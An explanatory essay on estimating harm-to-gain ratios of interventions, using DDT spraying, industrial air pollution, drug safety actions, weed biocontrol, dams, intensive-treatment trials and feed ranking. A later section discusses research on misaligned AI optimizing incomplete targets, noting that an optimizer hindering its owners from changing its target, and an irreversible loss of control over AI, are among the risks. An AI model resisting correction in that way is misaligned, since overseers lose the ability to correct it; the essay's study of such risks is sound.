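Comparing harm with gain requires a counterfactual, and a careless choice of one can reverse the result. American flood control, as described in the World Commission on Dams' *Dams and Development* (2000), is an example. The US government spent $38 billion on it between 1960 and 1985, mostly on dams and other structures. Yet average flood damage, adjusted for inflation, rose from $2.8 billion a year in 1934–63 to $4.6 billion in 1964–93. Comparing the two periods suggests that the dams failed, whereas the US Army Corps of Engineers says its dams and levees have prevented $387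 billion of damage since 1928. But some people built on floodplains because the dams made the land seem safe, and the Corps has no figures for flood damage in those areas. A fair counterfactual would therefore have no dams and fewer buildings on the floodplains.

Harm and gain must be measured in the same unit to be compared. Deaths are a good unit when the intervention is meant to save lives. Money can measure more kinds of harm, but using it requires putting a price on human life, and people disagree about that price.

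The ratio of harm to gain depends on the period measured, because harm often arrives later than the gain. The delivery firm with the new routes saves minutes from the first day, but back injuries can take years to develop, so a ratio calculated after six months would be too low. The ratio also depends on which people are counted. If the firm counts only injuries to its own staff, it leaves out harm to the children near the school.

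The ratio of harm to gain should reflect the uncertainty in both numbers. If the harm is between 10 and 30 deaths and the gain is between 50 and 100 lives saved, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.1 (10 divided by 100) to 0.6 (30 divided by 50).

### DDT house spraying and infant deaths

*Nonmalarial Infant Deaths and DDT Use for Malaria Control* (Chen and Rogan, 2003) supplies almost everything needed to calculate a ratio of harm to gain. Chen and Rogan asked whether spraying DDT inside African houses might kill about as many infants as it saved from malaria. They used published results, not counts of deaths in sprayed villages, to estimate how many infants would die if DDT harmed them in two ways that earlier studies had suggested.

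One way is premature birth. In a sprayed part of South Africa, people's blood contained about 17 times as much DDE, the breakdown product of DDT, as in an unsprayed area. In an American study, mothers with much less DDE than that already had about three times the usual odds of giving birth early. Chen and Rogan assumed a smaller effect, in which spraying raises premature births from 15% to 25% of all births. They also assumed, from a study in Malawi, that premature babies are twice as likely to die in infancy. If a full-term baby's risk of dying is 1 unit, the average risk rises from

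0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 = 1.15

to

0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.25,

an increase of about 9%. In sub-Saharan Africa, 108 of every 1,000 infants died, so 9% more is 9.7 extra deaths per 1,000 births.

The other way is through shorter breastfeeding. Breastfeeding protects babies against infections, and in North Carolina and Mexico, mothers with high levels of DDE in their milk stopped nursing about 40% sooner. African mothers typically nursed for 19 months. A 40% cut would leave 11 or 12 months and raise the share of babies weaned before their first birthday from about 25% to 50%. If weaned babies are twice as likely to die of an infection as those still nursing, the average risk would rise from 1.25 to 1.5 times that of a nursing baby, or by 20%. Infections caused 54 infant deaths per 1,000 births, about half the total, so a 20% rise would add 10.8 deaths per 1,000. Together, the two effects would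 come to 20.5 deaths per 1,000 births.

Chen and Rogan give the figures for the gain but do not add them up. Of every 1,000 African children, 175 died before the age of five. Malaria caused 20% of those deaths, and about 30% of the malaria deaths were of infants, or 10.5 infant deaths (175 × 0.2 × 0.3). Malaria in pregnant women caused another 3 to 8% of the 108 infant deaths, or 3.2 to 8.6. Ending malaria would therefore save about 14 to 19 infants per 1,000 births. The spraying would kill 20.5 infants per 1,000 births, 1.1 to 1.5 times as many as it would save.

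The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as the table shows. The last row assumes that people would otherwise have used insecticide-treated bed nets, and that the nets would have prevented half the malaria deaths at no risk to infants.

| Assumption | Extra deaths per 1,000 births | Deaths averted per 1,000 births | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both effects are real | 20.5 | 14–19 | 1.1–1.5 |
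| Only the effect on premature birth is real | 9.7 | 14–19 | 0.5–0.7 |
| Only the effect on breastfeeding is real | 10.8 | 14–19 | 0.6–0.8 |
| Neither effect is real | 0 | 14–19 | 0 |
| Both are real, and malaria deaths up to age five count | 20.5 | 38–44 | 0.5 |
| Both are real, and the alternative is bed nets | 20.5 | 7–10 | 2.1–3.0 |

Counting children up to age five more than halves the ratio, because malaria kills more children after their first birthday than before it. The true figure for that row would be somewhat above 0.5, since early weaning also raises the risk of death in the second year of life. No row includes the adults whom spraying protects, but every row is calculated as if spraying ended malaria completely, which overstates DDT's benefit.

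The weakest point, which Chen and Rogan acknowledge, is that no African study had shown either effect and both breastfeeding studies came from their own group. They concluded only that the possible harm was large enough to investigate, and the calculation supports that.

### The case against the estimate

Roberts, Curtis and colleagues (2004), in *Malaria Control and Public Health*, replied with evidence from places that had sprayed. In the South African study, nursing babies were 8.3 months old on average in the sprayed area and 7.7 months in the unsprayed one. Chen and Rogan had already objected that this study included only mothers who were still nursing and did not follow them over time. The criticism is fair, but an effect as large as they assumed should still have been visible. The nursing babies in a village would be about 9.5 months old on average if every mother nursed for 19 months,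 and about 6 months old if every mother stopped at 12. The two areas may have differed in other ways, but the nursing babies were older in the sprayed area, and the theory predicts that they would be younger.

In Guyana, DDT nearly eliminated malaria within two to three years without drug treatment, and infant deaths fell by 39%. By Chen and Rogan's figures, they should have risen slightly. Other conditions may also have improved in those years, and DDE builds up in the body, so some harm could have appeared later. Even so, such a large fall is hard to reconcile with harm that cancels the whole benefit. In Sri Lanka, recorded deaths from premature birth rose a little after spraying began, but the rise was slightly larger in the districts that used less DDT.

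Bouwman and colleagues found 22 studies of DDT and human health from 2009 alone. Twelve linked DDT or DDE to some condition, such as diabetes or a change in birth weight, and nine found no significant link. Bouwman and colleagues accept that DDT does far less harm than malaria. The ratio of harm to gain for house spraying is therefore probably well below 1 where the alternative is no malaria control, but there is little reason to think it is zero.

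### Interventions that nobody chose for their harm

Researchers study DDT because they already suspect it of causing harm. Looking at every intervention of a given kind is a better guide to what is typical, since a list of known disasters doesn't show how often interventions end in disaster.

In *Environmental Accounting for Pollution in the United States Economy*, Muller, Mendelsohn and Nordhaus (2011) compared the air pollution damage from each of 820 American industries in 2002 with the industry's *value added*, which is the value of what it produces minus the cost of the materials and services it buys. They started with a computer model of the year's actual emissions, added one ton of one pollutant at one place, and recalculated the deaths, illness, crop losses and other damage across the country to find how much damage that ton caused. They repeated this for six pollutants at 10,000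 sources and multiplied each result by the tons that the source emitted.

Air pollution in the U.S. did $184 billion of damage, a little under 2% of the $10.5 trillion that Conversable Economist's *Costs of Air Pollution in the U.S* (2011) gives as the size of the economy. In 11 of 19 broad sectors, including finance, retail and manufacturing, the damage was 1% of value added or less. But in seven industries it was clearly greater than value added. It was 6.7 times value added for waste incinerators, 5.1 times for oil-fired power plants and 2.2 times for coal-fired ones.

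These ratios depend heavily on the dollar value assigned to a life, because early deaths make up about 94% of the damage from coal. Muller and his co-authors valued the death of an average worker at $6 million and counted less for older people because they have fewer years left. Starting from $2 million instead lowers coal's ratio from 2.2 to 0.8. Counting every death at the full $6 million raises the ratio to 5.6, because most of the people killed by air pollution are old. The order of the industries hardly changes, so the study is much better evidence about which industries do the most harm for their size than about whether coal did more harm than good.

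Value added is also an incomplete measure of the gain. Electricity may be worth far more to a household than its price, and a sewage plant may be worth more to a city than its fees. A ratio above 1 therefore suggests that power plants polluted too much, not that Americans would have been better off without them. The measure of harm is incomplete too, because it leaves out damage from carbon dioxide. Including that damage, at the researchers' central estimate, raises the ratio for gas-fired plants from 0.3 to 1.3.

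For medicines, the nearest equivalent is a count of the safety actions regulators took after approving a drug. Downing and colleagues followed 222 new drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. Within ten years, 30.8% had a safety event, according to Healio (2017). The 123 events were three withdrawals, 61 new boxed warnings (the FDA's most prominent kind) and 59 public safety messages, according to a library blog post by katheride in *Hot Topics*.

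Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues (2025) extended this to 560 drugs approved up to 2019. AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act* reports that over a median of 12 years, 23.2% of the drugs had at least one such action, 14.5% received a new boxed warning and 1.4%, about eight drugs, left the market for safety reasons.

The share of drugs found to be harmful after approval depends on what counts as harm. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* (2026) finds a safety action for 69.2% of 52 cancer drugs, but most of these got only an ordinary new label warning, and two were withdrawn for safety reasons. The share also grows with time. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* (2026) cites an estimate that a drug has a 20% chance of a new boxed warning or a withdrawal within 25 years. Drugs for rare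 diseases took about eight times as long as others to reach their first safety action, probably because few people take them, which makes harm hard to notice.

None of these counts gives a harm-to-gain ratio. Regulators use a boxed warning to inform doctors of a risk, and many drugs with one still help far more people than they hurt. A withdrawal is a better sign that the harm outweighed the gain, but it doesn't show how many patients died.

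### Weeds and rivers

Governments have also released hundreds of species of foreign insects and other organisms to control invasive weeds. In *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?*, Suckling and Sforza (2014) looked for recorded damage to other plants from all 512 species released up to May 2012, and found none for 91.6% of them. Another 33 species did minimal damage, such as occasional feeding, and six did minor damage from which the plants recovered. Only four, or 0.8%, reduced the population of a plant they were not meant to attack.

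Those four include the cactus moth, which was released in the Caribbean and later reached Florida, where it threatens a rare prickly pear. Another is a weevil released in North America in 1969 to eat thistles. Researchers first tested whether it would eat crops, but officials at the time gave little weight to the native thistles it also eats.

The figure of 0.8% is probably too low. Most programs never carried out follow-up studies, although Suckling and Sforza argue that a collapsing plant population would be hard to miss. The figure also counts species that died out soon after release and so couldn't do lasting harm. In New Zealand, about 36% of species failed to establish themselves. If the same was true worldwide, about 330 species survived, and the share that did serious harm would be 1.2%. The species that died out brought no lasting benefit either. Only 24% of New Zealand's cases brought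 a clear benefit against the weed, so a ratio of harm to gain for the whole set would compare a few serious harms with a minority of successes.

Large dams are the hardest to judge. *Anticipation, significance and response to ecosystem impacts of large dams* (Clarke, 2000) describes a survey of 125 dams in 52 countries for the World Commission on Dams. *A Watershed in Global Governance?*, an assessment of the Commission, puts the same survey at 150 dams. Only 87 projects supplied data on ecosystems, and the others may have had more harm to hide or just poorer records.

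Across the 87 projects, almost 60% of the recorded ecosystem effects were unanticipated before construction, and 67% were negative. The World Commission on Dams does not report how many were both. Because the two shares add up to about 127%, at least about 27% of the effects must have been both unanticipated and negative, and at most 60% could have been. The survey can't show what share of dams did serious harm, because it reports shares of effects rather than dams and counts a small change in water temperature as much as the loss of a fishery.

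The share of effects that were unanticipated fell from 83% for dams built before 1950 to 36% for those built in the 1990s. Better environmental studies probably explain some of the drop. But only three of the dams were built before 1950, and those from the 1990s had been standing for less than a decade, so unexpected effects had had little time to appear.

### A few interventions do most of the harm

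| Interventions | Number | Most serious harm recorded | Share with that harm | The rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American industries | 820 | Air pollution damage clearly above value added | 0.9% | Close to zero in most sectors |
| New drugs | 560 | Withdrawal for safety | 1.4% | About 22% had only a warning or safety message, 77% had neither |
| Organisms released against weeds | 512 | Decline of another plant's population | 0.8% | 7.6% did slight damage, 91.6% none on record |
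| Large dams | 87 | Not reported for each dam | Unknown | Almost 60% of effects were unanticipated |

The share of interventions found to do serious harm is about 1% in each case largely because of where researchers happened to set the threshold. If a boxed warning counted as serious harm, the share for drugs would be at least 14.5%.

The finding that harm is spread unevenly is sounder, at least for industries. Muller and his co-authors list 17 with especially high damage or an especially high ratio. By their figures, these 17 caused about $136 billion of damage, or 74% of the total, and coal-fired power alone caused 29%. The other 803 industries caused the remaining $48 billion. In the weed-control record, too, most cases caused no known damage and a few caused severe damage. Harm from drugs may also be uneven, but nobody can tell from a count of warnings, because one drug that millions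 of people take could do more harm than a hundred rarely used ones.

Harm from air pollution was so uneven across American industries that the average is a poor guide to any one of them. The average industry did about $224 million of damage, but most did far less, and coal-fired power did nearly 240 times as much. An official who knew only that air pollution cost under 2% of national income might reasonably have treated it as a minor problem everywhere.

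When a few interventions do most of the harm, a small sample will often make interventions look much safer than they are, even if the sample is unbiased. Suppose 99 of every 100 interventions do 1 unit of harm each and the hundredth does 1,000, so the true average is about 11. Someone who studies 50 interventions chosen at random from a very large number has about a 60% chance of missing all the large harms and reporting an average of 1.

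The result also depends on which average people use. If one project brings a gain of 100 and a harm of 10, and another a gain of 1 and a harm of 5, their ratios of harm to gain are 0.1 and 5, which average 2.55. That suggests the harm far exceeded the gain, but the total harm is only 15 for a total gain of 101, a ratio of 0.15. The totals are the right way to judge whether a whole program was worth it, while the individual ratios are more useful for deciding which project to stop. Neither shows where the most harm is. Waste incinerators had three times coal's ratio but did less than a tenth of its damage.

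### Harms that resist a common unit

Suckling and Sforza rated the damage to plants on a five-step scale from minimal to massive, rather than in money. "Massive" includes rapid population decline and the loss of a species. Readers can use the scale to compare the harm done by a moth with that done by a weevil, but they can't calculate a harm-to-gain ratio from it, because a major harm is not a fixed number of moderate ones.

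Economists can ask people what they would pay to save a species, but the answers vary. Because extinction is permanent, the estimated loss also depends on how heavily future years are discounted. Suppose people value a rare cactus at $1 million a year. At a discount rate of 3%, losing it forever costs about $33 million in today's money. At 1%, it costs $100 million. The Commission on Dams concluded that many dams had caused irreversible losses of species and ecosystems, and any price put on those losses would depend on the discount rate chosen.

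Who bears the harm can matter as much as its size. The Commission found that poor people, other vulnerable groups and future generations tend to bear more than their share of a dam's harms and receive less than their share of its benefits. It therefore considered it unfair to approve a dam simply because its total gains exceed its total losses. Even a low ratio of harm to gain, such as 0.3, may describe a dam that gives a city cheap electricity while a fishing village loses its living.

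Bouwman and colleagues argue that families whose houses are sprayed with DDT have a claim to information about its risks, and to less exposure where possible, even if the spraying saves many more lives than it takes. These families often hear little about the risks, whereas patients who take a medicine learn about its side effects and can seek help for them.

Lost trust may be the hardest harm to measure. If parents learn that officials hid the risks of a spraying program, some may refuse a vaccine ten years later. The harm would depend on which disease arrives and how many people refuse, and nobody could know either of these things when the spraying began.

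## Whether harm grew as optimization became more intense

The ratio of harm to gain can change with an optimizer's *intensity*, meaning how hard it pushes on its target. Intensity may be the dose of a drug, the strictness of a goal, the area under irrigation or the accuracy of a prediction. A mathematical model gives reasons to expect the ratio to rise with intensity, and in some cases researchers have varied the intensity and measured the results.

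### A platform that optimizes two of four attributes

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world as a list of attributes that people want more of. The attributes compete for a limited resource, and the optimizer's target includes only some of them. In the paper's example, people care about four attributes of a platform that recommends content: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. *Utility*, the overall value to people, is the sum of all four. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. The platform's target is the sum of advertising revenue and engagement quality alone, partly because community wellbeing is extremely hard to measure.

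Suppose revenue and quality start at 2 each, and diversity and wellbeing at 6 each. The squares add up to 80, which leaves some slack. The platform then raises revenue and quality equally, and lowers the other two only when it has to. The last column divides the loss in diversity and wellbeing at each step by the gain in the target.

| Revenue and quality, each | Diversity and wellbeing, each | Target | Utility | Harm-to-gain ratio of the step |
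|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 16 | – |
| 3.74 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 0.8 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 | 2 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 | 14 |

Moderate optimization helped. The first step used up the slack without lowering diversity or wellbeing. The second lowered both but still raised utility, because the resource each attribute uses grows with its square, so raising a low attribute takes less than lowering a high one frees. After that, the losses outweighed the gains. By the time utility fell back to its starting value of 16, the target had reached 99% of its maximum, so the platform ended up worse than it started only because it pursued the last 1%.

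The early benefit depends on the starting point. If all four attributes started at 5, the platform would do harm from the first step, but if they started at 3, utility would be 12 and even the last row of the table would be an improvement. The benefit also depends on the optimizer wasting nothing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that a wasteful optimizer could immediately cut wellbeing drastically for a tiny gain in revenue.

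### Why the loss can grow without limit

Their main theorem is that, under two conditions, optimizing an incomplete target eventually pushes utility below any given level. If the level is 10, the acceptable states are the possible states of the world with a utility of at least 10, and one of them scores highest on the target. Taking a little from an attribute the target omits, and using the freed resource to raise one it includes, produces another possible state with a higher score. This new state can't be acceptable, because it scores higher than the best acceptable state. An optimizer that keeps approaching the best possible score will therefore eventually score higher than every acceptable state, and utility will stay below 10 from then on. The same argument works for any other level, even minus one million.

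One condition is that a highest-scoring acceptable state exists. This holds if moving far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable, but it might fail if ever more revenue could make up for ever less wellbeing.

The other condition is that at least one unnamed attribute can fall far enough. In the table, neither diversity nor wellbeing can, because reducing them below zero frees no resource. Utility therefore never drops below 14.1. Suppose instead that each unit below zero freed one more unit of the resource. If diversity and wellbeing fell to −50 each, they would free 100 units, and revenue and quality could rise to 10 each. The target would be 20 and utility −80, and the platform could keep raising the target by reducing diversity and wellbeing further.

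Many omitted variables have a floor. Neither the Aral Sea's fish catch nor India's vulture population could fall below zero. In such cases the prediction of unlimited loss matters less than the shape of the curve, in which each further gain in the target causes little loss at first and much more near the maximum. The theorem also does not establish how soon the losses begin, and a real optimizer may stop long before its target nears the maximum.

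### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the target leaves something out. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study a target that measures the right thing with an error. They write the target as *M* = *G* + *ξ*, where *G* is the goal and *ξ* is the error. In a feed, *G* could be how much a reader values a post and *M* the engagement it attracts. Showing only posts with *M* above a cutoff *m* optimizes for *M*, and raising *m* makes the optimization more intense.

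They distinguish four outcomes. If Goodhart's law doesn't apply, the proxy stays informative and the goal rises to its maximum. In the *benign* form, the proxy becomes less and less useful for identifying the best of the top options, but the goal still rises to its maximum. In the *weak* form, the goal stops improving before it reaches its maximum. In the *strong* form, it falls to its minimum.

The outcome depends on how extreme the errors can be and how they are related to the goal. If the goal and the error both follow bell curves and the goal varies more, the result is benign. For example, if the two are unrelated and the goal has three times the variance of the error, about three quarters of a very high score is real value. If extreme errors are much more common than extreme values of the goal and unrelated to them, the result is weak. Posts with a million replies then probably got them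 through some accident, such as a quarrel between two celebrities, and are on average no better than other posts.

The strong form can arise when large errors also tend to go with low value, as when people reply to a post because they hate it. In the case that Majka and El-Mhamdi work out, the average value of the selected options shrinks in proportion to 1/*m*^(*b* − 1), where *m* is the cutoff and a larger *b* means that extreme errors are rarer. Doubling the cutoff reduces the average value to a quarter if *b* is 3, and to a sixteenth if *b* is 5. Rarer extreme errors make the average value fall faster, the opposite of what happens when errors are unrelated to the goal, so a designer could not predict the outcome from the frequency of large errors alone. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies of how common extreme errors are in real applications.

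### Trials of strict and loose targets

The cleanest evidence comes from trials that randomly assigned patients to a stricter or looser target for the same measurement. ACCORD and NICE-SUGAR tested targets for blood sugar, CHOIR for haemoglobin (the protein that carries oxygen in the blood), and SPRINT for systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two readings.

| Trial | Patients | Stricter target | Looser target | Deaths, stricter | Deaths, looser |
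|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACCORD | 10,251 with type 2 diabetes and high heart risk | HbA1c below 6% | HbA1c of 7.0–7.9% | 257 | 203 |
| NICE-SUGAR | 6,104 in intensive care | 81–108 mg/dL | 180 mg/dL or less | 829 | 751 |
| CHOIR | 1,432 with kidney disease and anaemia | 13.5 g/dL | 11.3 g/dL | 125, including major heart problems and strokes | 97, including major heart problems and strokes |
| SPRINT | 9,361 with high heart risk and no diabetes | below 120 mm Hg | below 140 mm Hg | about 155 | about 210 |

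The ACCORD trial tested a stricter target for HbA1c, the share of haemoglobin with sugar attached, which reflects average blood sugar over recent months. The organisers expected the stricter target to prevent heart attacks and strokes, according to *Revisiting clinical trials on glycemic control and cardiovascular risk*. They stopped the strict treatment after about three and a half years because it had led to roughly one extra death for every 95 patients. NEJM Clinician reports that after five years, by which time doctors had relaxed the target, 7.6% of the strictly treated patients had died, compared with 6.4% of the others. After about nine years, the difference in deaths from all causes was no longer clear, but the strictly treated patients still had a higher risk of death from heart disease and strokes, by 20%, according to *Nine-Year Effects of 3.7 Years of Intensive Glycemic Control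 on Cardiovascular Outcomes*.

The deaths in ACCORD may have resulted from how aggressively doctors had to lower blood sugar, rather than from the level they reached. *Glucose control and cardiovascular outcomes* compares ACCORD with ADVANCE, another large trial. Strict treatment brought HbA1c to 6.4% in both, but deaths rose by 22% in ACCORD and fell by a statistically insignificant 7% in ADVANCE. ACCORD's patients had started at 8.1% and ADVANCE's at 7.2%, so ACCORD's doctors had to lower it about twice as far. Severe hypoglycaemia, or dangerously low blood sugar, affected 16.2% of ACCORD's strictly treated patients and 2.7% of ADVANCE's, but a later analysis summarised by NEJM Clinician attributed few of the deaths to it.

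A trial of 1,548 surgical patients at a single hospital found in 2001 that strict control of blood sugar reduced deaths in intensive care. A second trial there did not confirm the reduction, but many professional bodies recommended strict control and hospitals adopted it quickly, according to *Intensive glucose control in critically ill adults*. The much larger NICE-SUGAR trial, reported in *Intensive versus conventional glucose control in critically ill patients* (2009), found that strict control increased deaths. Within 90 days, 27.5% of patients with the strict target had died, compared with 24.9% of those with the looser one, or about one extra death for every 38 patients given the strict target.

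Severe hypoglycaemia occurred in 6.8% of patients with the strict target and 0.5% with the loose one. In a later analysis of the trial, patients with worse hypoglycaemia were more likely to die. But the link was also strong in patients who had severe hypoglycaemia without receiving insulin, so low blood sugar may partly be a sign that someone is already dying.

In the CHOIR trial, doctors treated patients with chronic kidney disease to a higher or lower haemoglobin target using epoetin, a drug that makes the body produce more red blood cells. *Correction of anemia with epoetin alfa in chronic kidney disease* reports a 34% higher risk of death, heart attack, stroke or hospital treatment for heart failure with the higher target. Of the 222 events in the two groups, 65 were deaths. Quality of life improved about equally in both groups, so the higher target brought patients no noticeable benefit.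 In a larger trial, TREAT, a high haemoglobin target did not clearly change the combined risk of death and cardiovascular events but nearly doubled the risk of stroke. British guidelines later lowered the target to 10–12 g/dL, according to *Erythropoiesis-stimulating agent dosing, haemoglobin and ferritin levels in UK haemodialysis patients 2005–13*.

In the SPRINT trial, 3.3% of patients given the stricter blood pressure target died, compared with 4.5% of the others, or one death fewer for every 83 patients, according to Wiki Journal Club. *Lipids, blood pressure and kidney update 2015* reports that strictly treated patients took an average of 2.8 drugs instead of 1.8, and that their average blood pressure after a year was 121 instead of 136. They also fainted more often and had more kidney injuries, so harm grew with the intensity of treatment, though the benefit outweighed it. The organisers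 stopped the trial early because of the good results, which tends to exaggerate a benefit. ACCORD tried the same two targets on 4,733 people with diabetes, and *Heterogeneity of Treatment Effects for Intensive Blood Pressure Therapy* notes that the stricter one did not significantly reduce major heart problems and strokes.

### What two targets can reveal

The four trials don't necessarily contradict each other. In the platform example, comparing the first two rows suggests that harder optimization is better, while comparing the last two suggests that it is worse, even though all the rows come from one curve. SPRINT may have tested targets on the rising side of such a curve and NICE-SUGAR on the falling side. NICE-SUGAR also doesn't show that blood sugar should be left alone, because doctors controlled it in both groups.

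A comparison of two targets also can't show whether harm rises steadily with intensity (a *dose-response*) or begins only above a *threshold*. That takes at least three targets. *Evaluating Darbepoetin Treatment Strategies for Managing Anaemia in Haemodialysis Patients* used British health records, without randomization, to imitate a trial with three haemoglobin targets. Over eight months, it found no evidence of more deaths with a target of 10.5–12.5 g/dL than with one of 9.5–11.5, but a possible increase with 12.5–14.5. This fits either a threshold between the middle and highest ranges or a steady rise that was too small to detect at the middle target.

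Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate in advance the point at which optimizing a proxy becomes harmful, and that developers should therefore limit how hard they optimize general-purpose AI. The blood sugar trials support the first claim, since doctors had a successful trial to guide them and still chose a target that killed more patients. But the trials also show that people can find out whether they have passed that point if they test two intensities on comparable groups and stop when one group does worse. Such a test might come too late for the harm that concerns Maier and colleagues, an irreversible loss of control over AI. They also claim that the strong form of Goodhart's law is plausibly the default, but this has less support because Majka and El-Mhamdi demonstrated the strong form for one particular pairing of goal and error.

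### Does better prediction make a feed worse?

For software that ranks posts, more intense optimization could mean more accurate prediction. According to a Stanford news story, *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage*, a study of X showed that the better the algorithm gets at reading people's behavior, the further it drifts from what they care about, but the study did not test this.

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) studied 715 American X users recruited in September and October 2024. The users answered a survey about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and hedonism. A browser extension collected posts from the accounts they followed and from their ranked feeds, and a language model labelled the values each post expressed. The study then compared how each user ranked the values with how common those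 values were among the followed accounts, and with how strongly X's algorithm promoted them. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order, and −1 the reverse order.

The correlation with users' values was 0.30 for the posts of accounts they followed and −0.15 for what the ranking promoted. People therefore chose accounts that roughly matched their values, and X tended to promote the posts from those accounts that were a poorer match. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a repeat of the study, the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

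Epstein and colleagues suggest replies are responsible. The posts that people liked or reposted fitted their values fairly well, but the posts they replied to fitted much less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. Replies made up only 6.8% of reactions, but X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. If people reply to posts that annoy them, the software may learn to show them more such posts. The evidence is thin, because the researchers recorded only 961 reactions by 149 people, which would include about 65 replies. The researchers say the explanation still needs a causal test.

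404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, who agreed that the reply predictor had been the largest source of "ragebait". He wrote that giving it 15 times more weight for friends' posts had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude, but the article includes no data supporting this. Even if he is right, X changed which replies the target rewarded, not how accurately the software predicted them.

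The study shows a gap between people's values and one version of the algorithm at one time. To find out whether better prediction widens the gap, researchers would have to compare how a weak predictor and a strong one rank the same posts for the same people, with the weights fixed. The gap could also shrink, because a better predictor might identify more of the posts that people like and repost, which do match their values.

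### Dose-response, threshold or neither

The best evidence outside medicine that harm increased with the dose comes from the randomized rice plots, where heavier doses of two insecticides left more planthoppers. In simulated food webs, fishing prey fish less heavily did much less damage to other species for a modest loss of catch. This resembles the platform example, where the final steps of optimization did much harm for a modest gain. Weaker evidence comes from American rents, which rose with the share of a neighborhood's apartments that used the same pricing program.

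The Aral Sea is the clearest case of a threshold, since expanding irrigation did not reduce its inflow until the 1960s. In German towns with two or three petrol stations, margins rose only once every station had adopted pricing software. In the antibiotic trial in AIDS patients, deaths more than quadrupled when the dose doubled, but barely rose when it doubled again. The harm may have begun at a threshold between the first two doses, or it may have risen steeply and then levelled off.

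In most of the other cases, the effect of intensity can't be separated from other changes over time. Portfolio insurance grew fourfold in the months before the crash of 1987, but there was only one crash, so the harm can't be compared at different levels of use. Since 2009, social media companies have gained users and improved their predictions, but politics also changed for many other reasons, and the experiments mostly switched ranking on or off or changed what it favored, rather than varying its intensity. Diclofenac spread across India as the vultures died, but the estimate of human deaths comes from comparing districts by how well they suited vultures, not by how much of the drug farmers used.

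Harm can also build up while intensity stays the same. Salt accumulates in a badly drained field even if the farmer never uses more water, and the rise in salt could be mistaken for an effect of more intense irrigation. Comparing fields that received different amounts of water over the same years would avoid that mistake.

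## What happened when the missing variable was added to the target

When people notice what a target leaves out, they can correct it in several ways. To slow its vans near the school, the delivery firm can add a *term* to the target, such as a two-minute penalty for each fast drive past the gates. The software will still choose a fast drive past the gates if it saves three minutes. The firm can instead set a *limit* of 20 miles an hour on that street. The limit holds however much time a faster van would save, but the target still doesn't reward driving slower than 20. To deal with the wet boxes, the firm can *replace the proxy* and count a parcel as delivered only once the customer confirms that it is dry. It can also *revise* the whole target every few months, according to what has got worse.

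### When regular revision works

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimizing an incomplete target can ruin whatever the target omits. They also prove that a target covering only a few attributes can keep raising utility if someone keeps changing which attributes it covers.

The target should contain the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*, which is roughly the utility gained by putting one more unit of the limited resource into an attribute. If *U* is utility, *C* the resource used and *s* the attribute's level, sensitivity is (∂*U*/∂*s*) / (∂*C*/∂*s*). In the content platform example, each attribute adds *s* to utility and uses *s*² of the resource, so its sensitivity is 1/(2*s*) and the target should contain the attributes with the lowest levels.

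At one point in that example, the platform had raised revenue and quality to 7 each and let diversity and wellbeing fall to 1 each, for a utility of 16. If the owners then switch the target to diversity and wellbeing, the platform moves resources back from revenue and quality. Utility rises to its maximum of 20 when all four attributes reach 5. All the sensitivities are then equal, and the owners should stop. If they wait too long, diversity and wellbeing rise to 7, revenue and quality fall to 1, and utility returns to 16.

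The guarantee holds only under demanding conditions. The owners must know the sensitivity of every attribute, including community wellbeing, which is very hard to measure. The optimizer must lower an omitted attribute only to raise one in the target. Without that condition, the owners can guarantee only that they lose nothing, by switching the optimizer off immediately. The optimizer must also change the world slowly compared with how often the owners check, and must not hinder them from changing the target. Even then, they are guaranteed only some improvement on the starting point, however small.

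Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analyse a strict limit that holds every omitted attribute at its starting level, so any gain in the target is a gain in utility. In the platform example, which began with diversity and wellbeing at 6, this limit would have stopped the platform at a utility of 19.5, close to the maximum. But if the owners had imposed it only after both had fallen to 1, it would have kept utility at 16. The limit also requires the optimizer to keep unchanged many attributes that nobody has listed.

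### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the feed would favor exchanges with friends and family over passive viewing, which research had linked to worse mental health. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal report based on internal documents, describes a less public motive, the company's fear that people would eventually stop using Facebook. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017.

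Facebook could not observe whether an exchange was meaningful, so it assigned points to each type of interaction. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5, and a significant comment or reshare 30, with multipliers that depended on how the people were connected. Before multipliers, a holiday photo with 100 likes and two significant comments would earn 160 points, while an insult with 20 likes and 20 significant comments would earn 620.

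The change partly did what Facebook wanted. People spent less time on the platform, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the fall in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. Users also found posts from close friends more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. But in surveys that summer, many said their feeds had got worse. Facebook's researchers found that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it drew comments and reshares. One Polish party's media team estimated that the new algorithm had led it to increase the share of its posts that were negative from half to 80%.

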